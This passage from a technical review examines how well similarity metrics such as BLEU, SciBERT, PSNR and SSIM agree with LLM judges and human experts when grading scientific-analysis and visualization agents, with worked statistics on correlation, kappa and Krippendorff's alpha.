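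*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) shows that the explanation is incomplete. People usually reverse a claim by changing a word or two, but restate it by writing a new sentence. In the paper's data, reversed claims had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful rewrites only about 0.06. A simple comparison of the two therefore confuses a change of meaning with the amount of rewording. Reversals moved the embedding less than rewrites in all 180 cases of that comparison, but more in 29 of 36 cases of the paper's factorial comparison. Reversals do affect embeddings, but ordinary rewording can easily have a larger effect.

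The simple comparison is misleading for research on embeddings, but it is the more relevant one for grading an agent, because agents word correct findings differently from the paper. A high cosine similarity could come from a faithful restatement or from a near-copy that reverses the finding.

Matching individual tokens doesn't solve this. In another *MindCopilot* case study, BERTScore, which works much like the SciBERT score, gave high similarity to a sentence that reversed cause and effect. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific answers with planted errors, reports BERTScores above 0.85 for plausible answers that inverted the facts. Raw BERTScores often cluster near the top of the scale, so 0.85 would be more informative beside the scores of correct answers. Still, the finding fits with *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of factuality evaluation, which concludes that neither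 overlap nor embedding metrics measure factual correctness.

### Six numbers in one average

Guo and colleagues combine the metrics as follows:

- Lexical score = (ROUGE-L + BLEU + word overlap) / 3
- Semantic score = (cosine + SciBERT + METEOR) / 3
- Overall score = the average of all six, which equals the average of the lexical and semantic scores

The reversed finding has a lexical score of 0.80, while the correct paraphrase has 0.12. METEOR counts as a semantic metric because it accepts synonyms, but in the example it behaves much like the lexical metrics.

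The paper's tables label all these scores "accuracy", which can mislead readers. An overall score of 27% is an average of metrics on very different scales, not the percentage of an agent's claims that are correct. Untrained models typically score above 50% on cosine similarity and below 4% on BLEU. The average also doesn't reliably identify bad analyses. The seven failure cases for which Guo and colleagues give a score range from 11% to 31%, while untrained agents average about 26% to 31%.

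Guo and colleagues also used these metrics to train their agents. In reinforcement learning, the component that writes the analysis received a higher reward when its text had a higher SciBERT similarity to the authors' passage. The planner and the critic learned from plans and critiques that had raised the lexical, semantic and overall scores. Even supervised training teaches a model the authors' phrasing, because the model learns to predict their passages word by word. Training may well have improved the analyses too, but higher scores on the same metrics are weak evidence that it did.

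### Comparing images pixel by pixel

For images, Ai and colleagues use three similarity metrics. *PSNR*, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends on the average squared difference between pixels in the same position (MSE):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE).

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255. PSNR is in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match.

*SSIM*, the structural similarity index, compares small patches in the same position instead of single pixels:

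SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

For patches x and y, μ is the average brightness, σ² is the variance, and σₓᵧ measures whether the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fraction stable in dark or uniform areas. The image's score is the average over its patches, and 1 means the images are identical.

*LPIPS*, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, is the visual counterpart of an embedding metric. It passes both images through a trained vision network and adds up the weighted differences between the features that the network computes at each position:

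LPIPS = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗₚ(x) − fₗₚ(y))‖².

Here fₗₚ stands for the features at position p in layer l, Nₗ for the number of positions, and wₗ for weights learned from human judgments of similarity. A lower LPIPS means the images look more alike.

All three compare the same positions in both images, which makes them sensitive to the camera. For example, a reference image of 100 by 100 pixels might show a black square, 20 pixels wide, on a white background. If an agent draws the square perfectly but 20 pixels too far to the right, 400 pixels are wrongly white and 400 are wrongly black. This means 8% of the image is wrong by the maximum amount, and PSNR is 11 dB. An agent that leaves the whole image white gets only the 400 pixels of the missing square wrong, so it scores higher, at 14 dB.

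The background matters just as much. If the square is in the right place but the background is mid-grey instead of white, PSNR drops to about 6 dB.

A different colour map can change nearly every coloured pixel while showing the same structures in the same data. If the task specified the colours, this is a real error, but a pixel-based metric can't distinguish it from an error in the data. Conversely, an image with the right colours but the wrong numbers on its colour bar would score well, although a reader would get every value wrong. A missing streamline that covers 0.5% of the image leaves PSNR at 23 dB or higher, even if the image was meant to show that streamline.

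Ai and colleagues therefore use these metrics only where the camera, lighting and background are fixed, which in practice means the tasks in ParaView, a widely used visualization program. They average the scores over front, side and diagonal views. Their framework can also render an agent's result again with a standard camera and background. Re-rendering removes accidental differences but could hide a wrong camera angle, so tasks that specify a viewpoint need a separate check for it.

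They also adjust the scores for unfinished tasks. If r is the share of cases that the agent completed, then

- scaled PSNR = r × average PSNR, and likewise for SSIM;
- scaled LPIPS = 1 − r × (1 − average LPIPS).

Without this step, an agent could get a high average by completing only the easy cases. However, the scaled score combines image quality with completion rate, so a scaled PSNR of 10 dB could come from an agent that completed every case at 10 dB or one that completed half of them at 20 dB.

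### Checking the answer itself

SciVisAgentBench also has checks that don't depend on resemblance. When an agent has to write a script, the code checker verifies that the file exists in the right place, runs it and looks for a successful visualization. Passing this check shows that the code works, but not that it draws the right thing.

Ai and colleagues also tried comparing the agent's script with a reference script using CodeBERT, a model trained on programming code and ordinary language. They dropped this measure from the final score because it often gave correct and incorrect scripts similar scores and missed small but critical differences. For example, a script that extracts a surface at the wrong data value may differ from the reference by a single number, while a correct script may use quite different commands.

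For multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, a program compares the agent's answer with the correct one. In one task, the agent must render a CT scan of a lobster and answer a multiple-choice question about its walking legs. This check is exact, but a right answer is only partial evidence of a good analysis, because the agent might have guessed or relied on general knowledge about lobsters instead of the scan.

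Software-state checks are more demanding. ParaView keeps a record of its settings, so a script can verify the data value at which the agent extracted a surface, the colour mapping, the rendering mode or the placement of the starting points for streamlines. One task on turbulence requires 50 starting points along a specified line, tubes with a radius of 0.3 around the streamlines, and the Turbo colour map. A program can read the radius directly, whereas a judge looking at the finished image could hardly tell 0.3 from 0.35. These checks can still reject a valid solution that reaches the same result with different settings, and they miss errors in any setting they don't cover.

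Some tasks produce data instead of a picture, and here the checks compare mathematical structures. If the agent has to find the critical points of a field, such as its peaks and valleys, a program pairs the predicted points with the correct ones as closely as possible and computes a score from the pairing. For tasks that divide the data into regions, it pairs the regions and computes the *Dice score*:

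Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

If the correct region has 100 cells, the predicted one has 80 and they share 72, the score is 144/180, or 0.8.

A *persistence diagram* represents each feature, such as a peak or a hole, as a point that records the data values at which the feature appears and disappears as a threshold moves through the data. The *Wasserstein distance* between two diagrams is the smallest total movement needed to match the points of one to the points of the other. An unmatched point moves to the diagonal, where features vanish as soon as they appear. If a feature should last from 1 to 5 and the agent's version lasts from 1 to 6, the point moves a distance of 1 under the usual measure. An invented feature that lasts only from 2 to 2.2 moves just 0.1, so the distance gives much less weight to noise than to prominent features. For merge trees, which show how regions join as the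 threshold changes, Ai and colleagues add a second distance that also accounts for the tree's structure.

These distances measure the required result, so the topology tasks need no model judge. However, a persistence diagram doesn't record where features are, so two different fields can have a distance of zero.

Rule-based metrics range from counting shared words to verifying the exact settings behind an image. When a judge and a state check disagree about a colour map, the judge is probably wrong, unless the checker has a bug or is too narrow. Agreement with the state check is therefore strong evidence that the judge can assess that property. Agreement with word overlap is much weaker evidence, and can count against a judge. For example, a judge that wrongly preferred "Model B outperforms A" to the correct paraphrase would agree with all four word-matching metrics.

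## Measuring agreement between the judge and the metrics

Guo and colleagues found that agents with high scores on the rule-based metrics also ranked higher with the judge, and they take this as support for both methods. They report matching trends but no correlation coefficient. The averages also come from different samples, since the metrics cover all 7,319 test items and the judge's scores cover 300 per system. The value of the agreement as evidence depends on how it is measured and on whether something other than good analysis could have raised both scores.

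### Four statistics

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x and y are the two scores and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relationship and −1 for a perfect falling line.

*Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures whether two scores put things in the same order. Without ties it simplifies to

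ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items.

Neither statistic depends on the units of the scores. This helps when comparing metrics with a judge, because a BLEU score of 3% and a clarity score of 65% have no common scale. It also means that a judge could correlate perfectly with people and still be systematically harsh, as *Judge's Verdict* (2025) points out. *From Charts to Code* (2025) found a milder case, in which multimodal models' scores for charts matched the order of human ratings better than their exact values and were consistently higher.

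*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters, corrected for chance. Both raters must use the same categories, so it suits comparisons between a program that passes or fails an output and a judge that answers yes or no. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write bug-finding tools, used kappa to compare a judge with a human majority. The two matched on 556 of 600 yes-or-no decisions, or 92.7%. The judge answered yes 334 times and the human majority 332 times, so they would be expected to match by chance on 50.6% of decisions. Kappa is therefore (0.927 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or 0.85.

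*Krippendorff's alpha* can handle numerical scores, more than two raters and missing ratings:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement across all pairs of ratings in the collection, whichever items they belong to. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference between the two ratings.

Suppose a program checks the settings behind four images and gives them 10, 9, 8 and 7 out of 10, while a judge gives them 7, 6, 5 and 4. Pearson and Spearman are both 1. But the two ratings of each image differ by 3, so D_o is 9, while the average squared difference across all pairs of the eight ratings is 8. Alpha is therefore 1 − 9/8, or about −0.13. The judge would pick the same best image as the program, but with a pass mark of 6 it would reject two images that the program accepts.

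### Whole systems and single outputs

The choice of which scores to correlate often matters more than the choice of coefficient. *System-level agreement* is computed from each system's average scores, and *item-level agreement* from the scores of individual outputs. The table below shows invented scores for three agents that each wrote four paragraphs. Each cell gives the metric score, then the judge's score.

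| Agent | Paragraph 1 | Paragraph 2 | Paragraph 3 | Paragraph 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 40 | 30, 40 | 20, 60 | 30, 60 | 25, 50 |
| B | 21, 50 | 31, 50 | 21, 70 | 31, 70 | 26, 60 |
| C | 22, 60 | 32, 60 | 22, 80 | 32, 80 | 27, 70 |

Each agent's average scores from the metric and the judge have a Pearson correlation of 1. The correlation is 0.10 across the 12 individual paragraphs and 0 within any one agent. The metric would rank these agents in the same order as the judge, but it would not help predict which of an agent's paragraphs the judge prefers.

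Averaging produces this effect whenever the differences between paragraphs are much larger than the differences between systems. Suppose both measures reflect the same system quality, and everything else that affects a paragraph's score is unrelated between them. Let τ be the standard deviation between systems, σ the standard deviation within a system, and n the number of paragraphs per system. If the ratio of τ to σ is the same for both measures, then

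- item-level correlation = τ² / (τ² + σ²);
- system-level correlation = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

The judge's averages for Anagent's six untrained models have a standard deviation of about 3 points. Guo and colleagues don't publish the standard deviation within a system, but 20 points is a plausible guess on a scale of 0 to 100. With 300 paragraphs per system, the formulas give an item-level correlation of 0.02 and a system-level correlation of 0.87. System averages can therefore correlate strongly even when the judge and the metrics barely agree about individual paragraphs.

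The judge and the metric can also agree about which of an agent's paragraphs are better but rank the agents differently. This can happen if the judge gives every paragraph by one agent an extra ten points for its writing style.

Correlations between averaged scores are often high. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), two judges scored 2,070 agent runs, and their scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 when averaged within each configuration. The absolute scores still depended on the judge.

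*DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for data-visualization agents, measures agreement between its judges and people separately for single rubric items, the total score on each task, and the ranking of models. It uses the intraclass correlation for the total scores and *Kendall's tau* for the rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, adjusted for ties.

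For some tasks, the total combines the rubric score with a data-integrity score from a program. If the human and judge totals both include the same program score, this shared component could inflate their agreement. A study should therefore measure agreement on the judge's own grades before combining them with other scores.

### Six untrained models

Guo and colleagues' six baselines are open models that write an analysis without the Anagent framework or any extra training.

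| Model | Size | Overall metric score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5 | 4B | 26.58 | 51.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B | 26.59 | 50.68 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4B | 26.76 | 53.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B | 27.31 | 56.87 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 8B | 27.34 | 56.83 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8B | 27.44 | 57.77 |

Size is in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. We calculated a Pearson correlation of 0.98 from these averages. The two measures rank two pairs of neighbouring models in opposite orders, so four models differ by one rank each. This makes Σd² 4 and the Spearman correlation, ρ, 1 − 24/210, or 0.89.

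Six points are very few, but such close agreement would still be unusual by chance, since only 12 of the 720 possible orders of six models give a Spearman correlation of 0.89 or more. However, the six models are related. They come from three families, each with a small and a large version, and every large model does better than every small one on both measures.

Model size can account for most of the correlation. A measure that ranked the three large models above the three small ones, but ordered the models within each group at random, would have an expected Spearman correlation of 0.77 with the metrics. It would reach 0.89 or more a quarter of the time. Within each size group, the correlation between the judge and the metrics is only 0.5, and three models per group are far too few to interpret that number.

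The two reversals also involve models that are nearly tied. InternVL-3.5 4B and Qwen2.5-VL 3B differ by 0.01 points on the metrics and 1.02 on the judge's scale. InternVL-3.5 8B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B differ by 0.03 on the metrics and 0.04 on the judge's scale. With 300 paragraphs and a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of a judge's average is about 1.2 points, so neither pair's order is reliable. The baselines show that both measures can distinguish larger models from smaller ones, but provide little evidence about finer distinctions.

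Rank correlations are less informative when scores fall in a narrow range. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for planning experiments, treats them as uninformative for two qualities on which the scores hardly varied, and emphasizes the average absolute difference between judge and human scores instead. That measure works only when both raters use the same scale, so it can't be used to compare a judge with BLEU.

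Adding the trained and untrained versions of Anagent gives 20 configurations. The Spearman correlation across all 20 is 0.93, using the metric results for agents that had no worked examples in their prompts. This is higher than the correlation for the baselines, but it hides the fact that the judge and the metrics lead to different conclusions about what to build.

An untrained Anagent with any of the three small models scores higher on the metrics than all three large models working alone. Its lowest score is 28.3, and the best large model scores 27.4. The judge reverses all nine comparisons, scoring the small models with Anagent between 52.7 and 56.1 and the large models alone between 56.8 and 57.8. Although the two measures have a correlation of 0.93, a team choosing between a larger model and a more elaborate agent would reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure it used.

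Some of the judge's differences are small, and the smallest is less than one point. Still, the example shows why a team should check agreement on the specific comparison it cares about. Easy comparisons, such as a trained Anagent against an untrained model, account for much of the overall correlation.

### How large the improvements are

Both measures improve after *supervised finetuning*, the training on the authors' passages. For Qwen3-VL-4B, Anagent with finetuning raises the overall metric score from 26.8 to 36.0, a gain of 34.6% over the untrained model. The judge's score rises from 53.5 to 63.5, a gain of 18.6%. The metric scores are for prompts with no worked examples, but the number of examples isn't given for the judge's scores. This probably matters little, because the metric gain is similar with one example, at 35.3%.

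By these percentages, the judge's gain is about half as large as the metrics' gain, but in points it is slightly larger (10.0 versus 9.3). A percentage gain depends on the starting score, and the metrics start much lower because BLEU and word overlap are low for nearly all independently written text. Neither comparison is very meaningful when the scales differ this much.

A better way to compare the finetuned agent's gains is to divide each by the gap between the weakest and strongest untrained baselines on the same measure. The gain is nearly 11 times the gap on the metrics (0.86 points), but only 1.4 times the gap on the judge's scale (7.09 points).

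The straight line through the six baselines rises by about 7.4 judge points for each metric point. If it also applied to finetuning, a metric gain of 9.3 points would add 68 points to the judge's score, bringing it to about 122 out of 100. The correlation of 0.98 among the baselines therefore can't be used to predict a finetuned agent's judge score from its metrics.

This may be because much of the metric gain comes from the model using more of the authors' words and phrases. For Qwen3-VL-4B, BLEU rises from 2.8 to 14.1 and word overlap from 10.1 to 19.7, while cosine similarity rises only from 55.4 to 63.0.

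The judge's five grades also rise unevenly. The table shows them for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Dimension | Untrained model | Anagent after finetuning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.8 | 57.2 | 4.3 |
| Completeness | 31.2 | 54.8 | 23.7 |
| Format | 74.2 | 83.8 | 9.7 |
| Clarity | 69.5 | 74.7 | 5.2 |
| Faithfulness | 61.2 | 73.8 | 12.7 |

Completeness contributes about 43% of the total gain, more than any other dimension, while accuracy contributes only 8%. The other models show a similar pattern. Across all six models, completeness rises by 20 to 24 points and accuracy by 3.5 to 9. The finetuned agents seem to cover much more of what the authors discuss, but to read the tables and figures only slightly more accurately.

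The metrics can rank two models differently from the judge's accuracy score even when they agree with its overall score. Finetuned Anagent with Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 34.1 on the metrics, compared with 27.4 for untrained Qwen3-VL-8B. The judge also gives the finetuned agent a higher overall score, 62.4 to 57.8, but a lower accuracy score, 50.3 to 52.8. The accuracy difference is small enough to be sampling error, but there is no sign that the finetuned agent's large lead on the metrics reflects more accurate analysis.

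The metrics and the judge also rank the models differently by how much they gain from finetuning. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has the smallest percentage gain on the metrics but the largest gain in the judge's scores, and the Spearman correlation between the six pairs of gains is about −0.3. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because all six judged gains lie between 10 and 12 points and another sample of 300 could easily change their order. Still, the result doesn't support using the size of a metric gain as a substitute for that of a judged gain.

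### Causes that could raise both scores

Two measures can rise together because the analyses improved or because training changed some other property that affects both. The two measures here share a reference, and several features of Anagent's training and design could also have affected both.

The most important factor is probably the finetuning data. Guo and colleagues trained the agents on 31,350 examples from AnaBench. An agent learns from these examples how paper authors phrase their analysis, which observations they tend to make about a table, and how they format them. Similar phrasing raises the word-matching metrics. Similar observations can raise the judge's completeness grade, and similar formatting can raise its format grade.

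Some of this is real progress, because analysing a figure includes knowing which results deserve comment, and an untrained model that lists every value in a table lacks that skill. But choosing the right results to comment on doesn't make the comments true, and accuracy rose less than any other grade in the example above.

Length may also contribute. Untrained GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B consistently wrote short analyses, whereas the authors' passages varied widely in length. After training, the Qwen agent's analyses varied much more in length. A longer paragraph has more room for the points the judge checks for, and it avoids BLEU's penalty for short texts. But length alone doesn't explain the gains. When Guo and colleagues told agents how long an analysis should be, the metric scores fell.

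Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B were trained with reinforcement learning after finetuning. The writing agent was rewarded for SciBERT similarity, with a bonus for staying between half and one and a half times the length of the authors' passage. The published results show little sign that the similarity reward inflated the SciBERT score in particular. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the SciBERT score rose by 1.9 points over finetuning alone, and the judge's overall score rose by 3.5. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the increases were 0.1 and 3.1. The similarity reward therefore seems a less serious concern than the earlier finetuning on the authors' text.

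Anagent's critic shares the judge's criteria, so it could raise the judge's score more than the metric scores. With small untrained models, adding the critic could lower the metric scores, which Guo and colleagues attribute to poor reflection by those models. A finetuned critic helped. They report no judge scores for a version without the critic, so its effect on the judge's score is unknown. Having the judge grade 300 paragraphs from a version without the critic would measure that effect.

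A more general test is to edit the finished paragraphs, as *A Judge Should Know What Changed* did with written claims. Rewording a paragraph should lower the word-matching metrics but not the judge's score. Changing a few values should lower the judge's accuracy grade but hardly affect those metrics. If the judge's score changes with the wording instead, its agreement with the metrics comes at least partly from style.

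### When completion drives the agreement

Ai and colleagues compare image metrics with their benchmark's overall scores in six settings on the ParaView tasks and likewise find the results consistent. The specialized agents are ChatVis, which writes ParaView scripts, and ParaView-MCP, which operates the program through predefined tools. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents.

| Agent and model | Overall score | Cases completed | Scaled PSNR | PSNR divided by completion |
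|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatVis, GPT-5.2 | 30.8 | 44.4% | 9.6 dB | 21.7 dB |
| ChatVis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.4 | 54.2% | 10.5 dB | 19.4 dB |
| ParaView-MCP, GPT-5.2 | 24.6 | 46.5% | 9.4 dB | 20.1 dB |
| ParaView-MCP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 53.5% | 12.0 dB | 22.4 dB |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.6 | 97.9% | 21.0 dB | 21.4 dB |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 60.2 | 95.1% | 21.3 dB | 22.4 dB |

The overall score consists mainly of the judge's grades, but it also includes checks of the output files, token use and running time, so it is an imperfect measure of the judge's opinion.

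We calculate a Spearman correlation of 0.77 between the overall score and scaled PSNR. Most of it comes from the gap between the two general agents and the four specialized settings. Among the four specialized settings alone, the correlation is 0.4, and 9 of the 24 possible orderings would give a correlation at least that high. The clearest disagreement is over the two specialized agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, where ParaView-MCP has the higher PSNR and ChatVis has the higher overall score. But ParaView-MCP's results varied considerably over three trials, so even this difference is uncertain.

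The completion rate affects both measures, because it is a factor in scaled PSNR and an agent that produces no image can't earn many points from the judge. Its Spearman correlation is 0.83 with both scaled PSNR and the overall score, so it predicts how agents rank on each measure slightly better than the other measure does.

Dividing scaled PSNR by the completion rate should recover the average for completed cases. The results, in the last column, are all between about 19 and 22 dB, while the scaled values range from 9 to 21 dB. Most of the general agents' advantage in PSNR therefore seems to come from finishing more cases, with little difference in how closely the finished images resemble the references.

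The division is only approximate. For ParaView-MCP with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it gives an SSIM of 1.01, although SSIM can't exceed 1. Rounding doesn't fully explain the excess, so Ai and colleagues probably scaled by a somewhat different completion rate. Their appendix gives slightly different rates alongside the scores from another judge, GPT-5.2. With those rates, average PSNR is between 18 and 22 dB and no SSIM value exceeds 1.

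The remaining agreement depends heavily on which rates are used. The Spearman correlation between unscaled PSNR and the overall score is about zero with the table's rates, but still about 0.75 with the appendix's rates. The published averages therefore can't show whether the judge's scores agree with PSNR on the quality of finished images.

Unscaled averages also favour agents that finish only the easier cases. A fairer comparison would use only the cases that every agent completed and correlate the judge's visual score with PSNR case by case. Completion would then be a separate result, which a program can measure without the judge or PSNR.

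### When separate programs decide success

*Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the judge's scores have practical consequences and separate programs measure the result. Mimosa assembles teams of agents for computational research tasks. A language model proposes a *workflow*, which specifies the agents, their instructions and tools, and how information passes between them. The agents then carry it out.

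The judge grades each attempt from 0 to 1 on how well it met the goal, how well the agents worked together, the quality of the output and the plausibility of the answer. Mimosa averages the four grades, makes one change to the workflow and tries again. It keeps the new version only if the average rises, and stops after ten rounds or when the score passes 0.9.

Legrand and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, a collection based on published research in fields such as bioinformatics and computational chemistry. The benchmark's programs check whether each task has been solved, without using the judge's scores. The table compares a single generated workflow with one that Mimosa refined using the judge.

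| Model running the agents | Single workflow | After judge-guided refinement | Change in solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.4% | 43.1% | +11 |
| GPT-4o | 18.6% | 21.6% | +3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 30.3% | −1 |

The result for DeepSeek-V3.2 suggests that the judge's scores and comments contained useful information about success, but it isn't conclusive because each result comes from a single run. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the difference of nearly 11 percentage points has a standard error of about 7. Comparing the same tasks across several runs would give a more precise estimate.

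The Claude Haiku 4.5 results show that a judge's score can rise without more tasks being solved. Mimosa rejects every change that fails to raise the judge's score, so the retained workflow's score can never fall within a run. Yet the refined workflows solved one task fewer than the single ones. Their code was more similar to the reference code, with CodeBERTScore, an embedding-based similarity measure, rising from 0.773 to 0.885. A researcher who had only the judge's score and CodeBERTScore would have seen both improve, although the success checks showed no improvement.

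These averages can't show how often the judge was right about individual attempts. A judge might reliably recognize complete failures but fail to tell a correct result from a plausible wrong one. In that case, refinement would help while the workflows were crashing and stop helping once they ran. Legrand and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave the correlation between judge scores and benchmark results to future work. Measuring it would require running the success check on every attempt, including those that Mimosa discarded.

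### Agreement on individual outputs

Few studies compare a judge with a program item by item. *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks whether tool-using agents follow required procedures, does so for 1,917 recorded runs. A rule-based check and a judge each decided whether the agent's answer was grounded in its tool results. The judge saw the question, the complete record of tool use and the answer, and had to decide whether the record supported every factual claim. The check and the judge agreed on 77.6% of runs, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09.

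The low kappa is easy to reconstruct. The judge accepted 6.4% of answers as grounded and the rule-based check accepted 20.9%. Both therefore rejected most answers, and with these rates they would agree by chance on

0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791 = 0.754

of the runs. The observed agreement is barely higher, and (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) is 0.09.

*AgentLTL* attributes the low kappa to this imbalance and concludes that the judge treats passing the rule-based check as necessary but not sufficient. The published rates don't support that conclusion. If every answer the judge accepted had also passed the check, the two would have agreed on 85.5% of runs, and kappa would have been 0.41. The actual agreement implies that only about 47 answers passed both. The judge accepted roughly 76 others that failed the check, more than half of all the answers it accepted.

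The imbalance limits kappa, but the judge and the check also disagree substantially about which answers are grounded. The check may reject a correct answer because of its wording, or the judge may accept a claim that the tool results don't support. The totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but someone could do so by reading all 76 answers, which would take a day or two.

Kappa doesn't show whether the judge is stricter or more lenient than the human annotator. *D3-Gym* (2026), which builds data-analysis tasks for agents, reports a kappa of 0.85 between a judge and a human annotator on 52 outputs. The judge was stricter in all four disagreements, which suggests that, if used to filter training data, it would discard some good examples but let few bad ones through. A report of kappa should therefore include the four counts used to calculate it: outputs both accepted, outputs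 both rejected, outputs only the judge accepted, and outputs only the human accepted.

*VegaChat* (2026) found that two automatic scores for charts aligned well with human ratings. The Spec Score compares a chart's code specification with that of a reference, and the Vision Score comes from a multimodal model. The ratings came from ten people, who judged how well 171 generated charts matched their references.

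The judge's scores and the metric's scores can both correlate with human ratings without agreeing with each other. If each had a correlation of 0.7 with the human ratings, the correlation between them could be anywhere from about −0.02 to 1. One might reflect people's opinions of the data and the other their opinions of its appearance. In that case, the two scores would be more useful together than two that always agreed.

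A judge's measured agreement can depend heavily on what it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two groups of human raters. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Rule-based metrics probably differ from one another at least as much as these two groups do. A statement that a judge "agrees with the metrics" should therefore name the metric, the statistic and the level.

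For Anagent, an item-level analysis would need almost no new computation, because the judge has already graded 6,000 paragraphs. With 300 pairs per configuration, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.06, which is small enough to tell weak agreement from none. Researchers should first calculate the correlation within each configuration, so that differences in model size and training can't produce it. They should also calculate it separately for accuracy, because agreement on format or completeness wouldn't show that either measure can detect a wrong value.

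The most informative paragraphs are those where the judge's score and the word-overlap score differ most. If the judge's score is high and the overlap is low, an expert can check whether the agent made a correct point in its own words or the judge missed an error in fluent prose. If the overlap is high and the judge's score is low, the paragraph may nearly copy the reference text but contain a wrong number. Reviewing fifty paragraphs of each kind would reveal more about the judge than calculating another correlation between system averages.

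## Checking the judge against human experts

When a judge and a metric disagree about a paragraph, someone who understands the figure has to decide which is right. Guo and colleagues recruited three experts in each of six fields: computer science, electronic engineering, biomedicine, mathematics, statistics and economics. The three experts in each field independently rated 50 analyses by agents running Qwen3-VL-4B and 50 of the authors' own passages, using the same five-dimension protocol as the judge, GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows the average ratings as percentages.

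| Dimension | Baseline, judge | Baseline, experts | Anagent, judge | Anagent, experts | Authors' text, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis consistency | 48.2 | 52.6 | 59.3 | 64.5 | 92.8 |
| Query-analysis alignment | 29.3 | 32.6 | 33.0 | 37.4 | 90.3 |
| Knowledge utilization | 67.6 | 71.2 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 93.7 |
| Format correctness | 70.2 | 72.2 | 76.4 | 80.6 | 99.4 |
| Grounding accuracy | 55.4 | 58.5 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 92.7 |
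| Overall | 54.15 | 57.43 | 63.04 | 67.58 | 93.78 |

The judge and the experts both score Anagent higher than the baseline on every dimension. The judge's scores are lower than the experts' in all ten comparisons, but only by 2.0 to 5.2 points. Overall, the judge scores the baseline 3.3 points lower than the experts do and Anagent 4.5 points lower, so Anagent's improvement is 8.9 points by the judge's scores and 10.2 by the experts'. This is good evidence that the judge's averages can be used to compare these two systems.

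The small gap between the judge's average score and the experts' is much weaker evidence about individual analyses, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. One grade on the 0-to-2 scale equals 50 percentage points. A judge that graded 20% of analyses one grade too low and 13% one grade too high would average 3.5 points below the experts, about the same as here, but a third of its grades would be wrong. Guo and colleagues report no item-level agreement between the judge and the experts.

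The reported Krippendorff's alphas of 0.82 to 0.97 measure agreement among the experts, not between the experts and the judge. They may also overstate how well the experts agree about the agents' analyses if they cover the authors' published passages too, because experts can agree that a published passage is better than a weak analysis without agreeing about which weak analysis is worse. For example, suppose that true quality has a standard deviation of 20 points within each group and that alpha is 0.70 for the agents' analyses alone. Adding an equal number of authors' passages that score 55 points higher, roughly the gap for query-analysis alignment, would raise alpha to about 0.87.

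The improvement that the experts confirmed also differs from the one in the judge's main results. There, finetuning raised completeness more than any other dimension, by at least 20 points for every model. In the expert study, the dimension that seems to correspond to completeness is query-analysis alignment, and it rose less than any other: 3.7 points according to the judge and 4.8 according to the experts. The match between the two sets of names is fairly safe, since each of the judge's baseline scores here is within two points of its presumed counterpart in the main results. (It also suggests that "knowledge utilization" is really the clarity grade.)

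Guo and colleagues don't specify which version of Anagent the experts rated. The rated version's alignment score of 33.0 is close to the untrained version's completeness score of 31.8, but its overall score is closer to the finetuned version's. Either way, the experts have not clearly confirmed the large gain in completeness.

The experts rated the authors' passages at 93.78%, which supports using those passages as references. The judge's prompt treats the authors' passage as the truth, and an expert who did the same would have to give it full marks for accuracy and completeness. The experts didn't, so they probably checked the passages against something else, such as the table or figure. If they did this for the agents' analyses too, they may have used evidence that the judge lacked. If the experts could tell which texts came from the published papers, that could also have raised their ratings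 of those texts.

### Twelve visualization experts

Ai and colleagues report agreement on individual scores. They selected 21 tasks and had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce an image for each. Twelve experts scored the images from 0 to 10 on a total of 65 criteria, with the same task description, reference image and rubric as the model judges. Three models each scored the images five times, and the researchers compared each model's average scores with the experts' averages.

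| Judge | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.808 | 0.830 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.806 | 0.815 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.764 | 0.789 | 1.69 |

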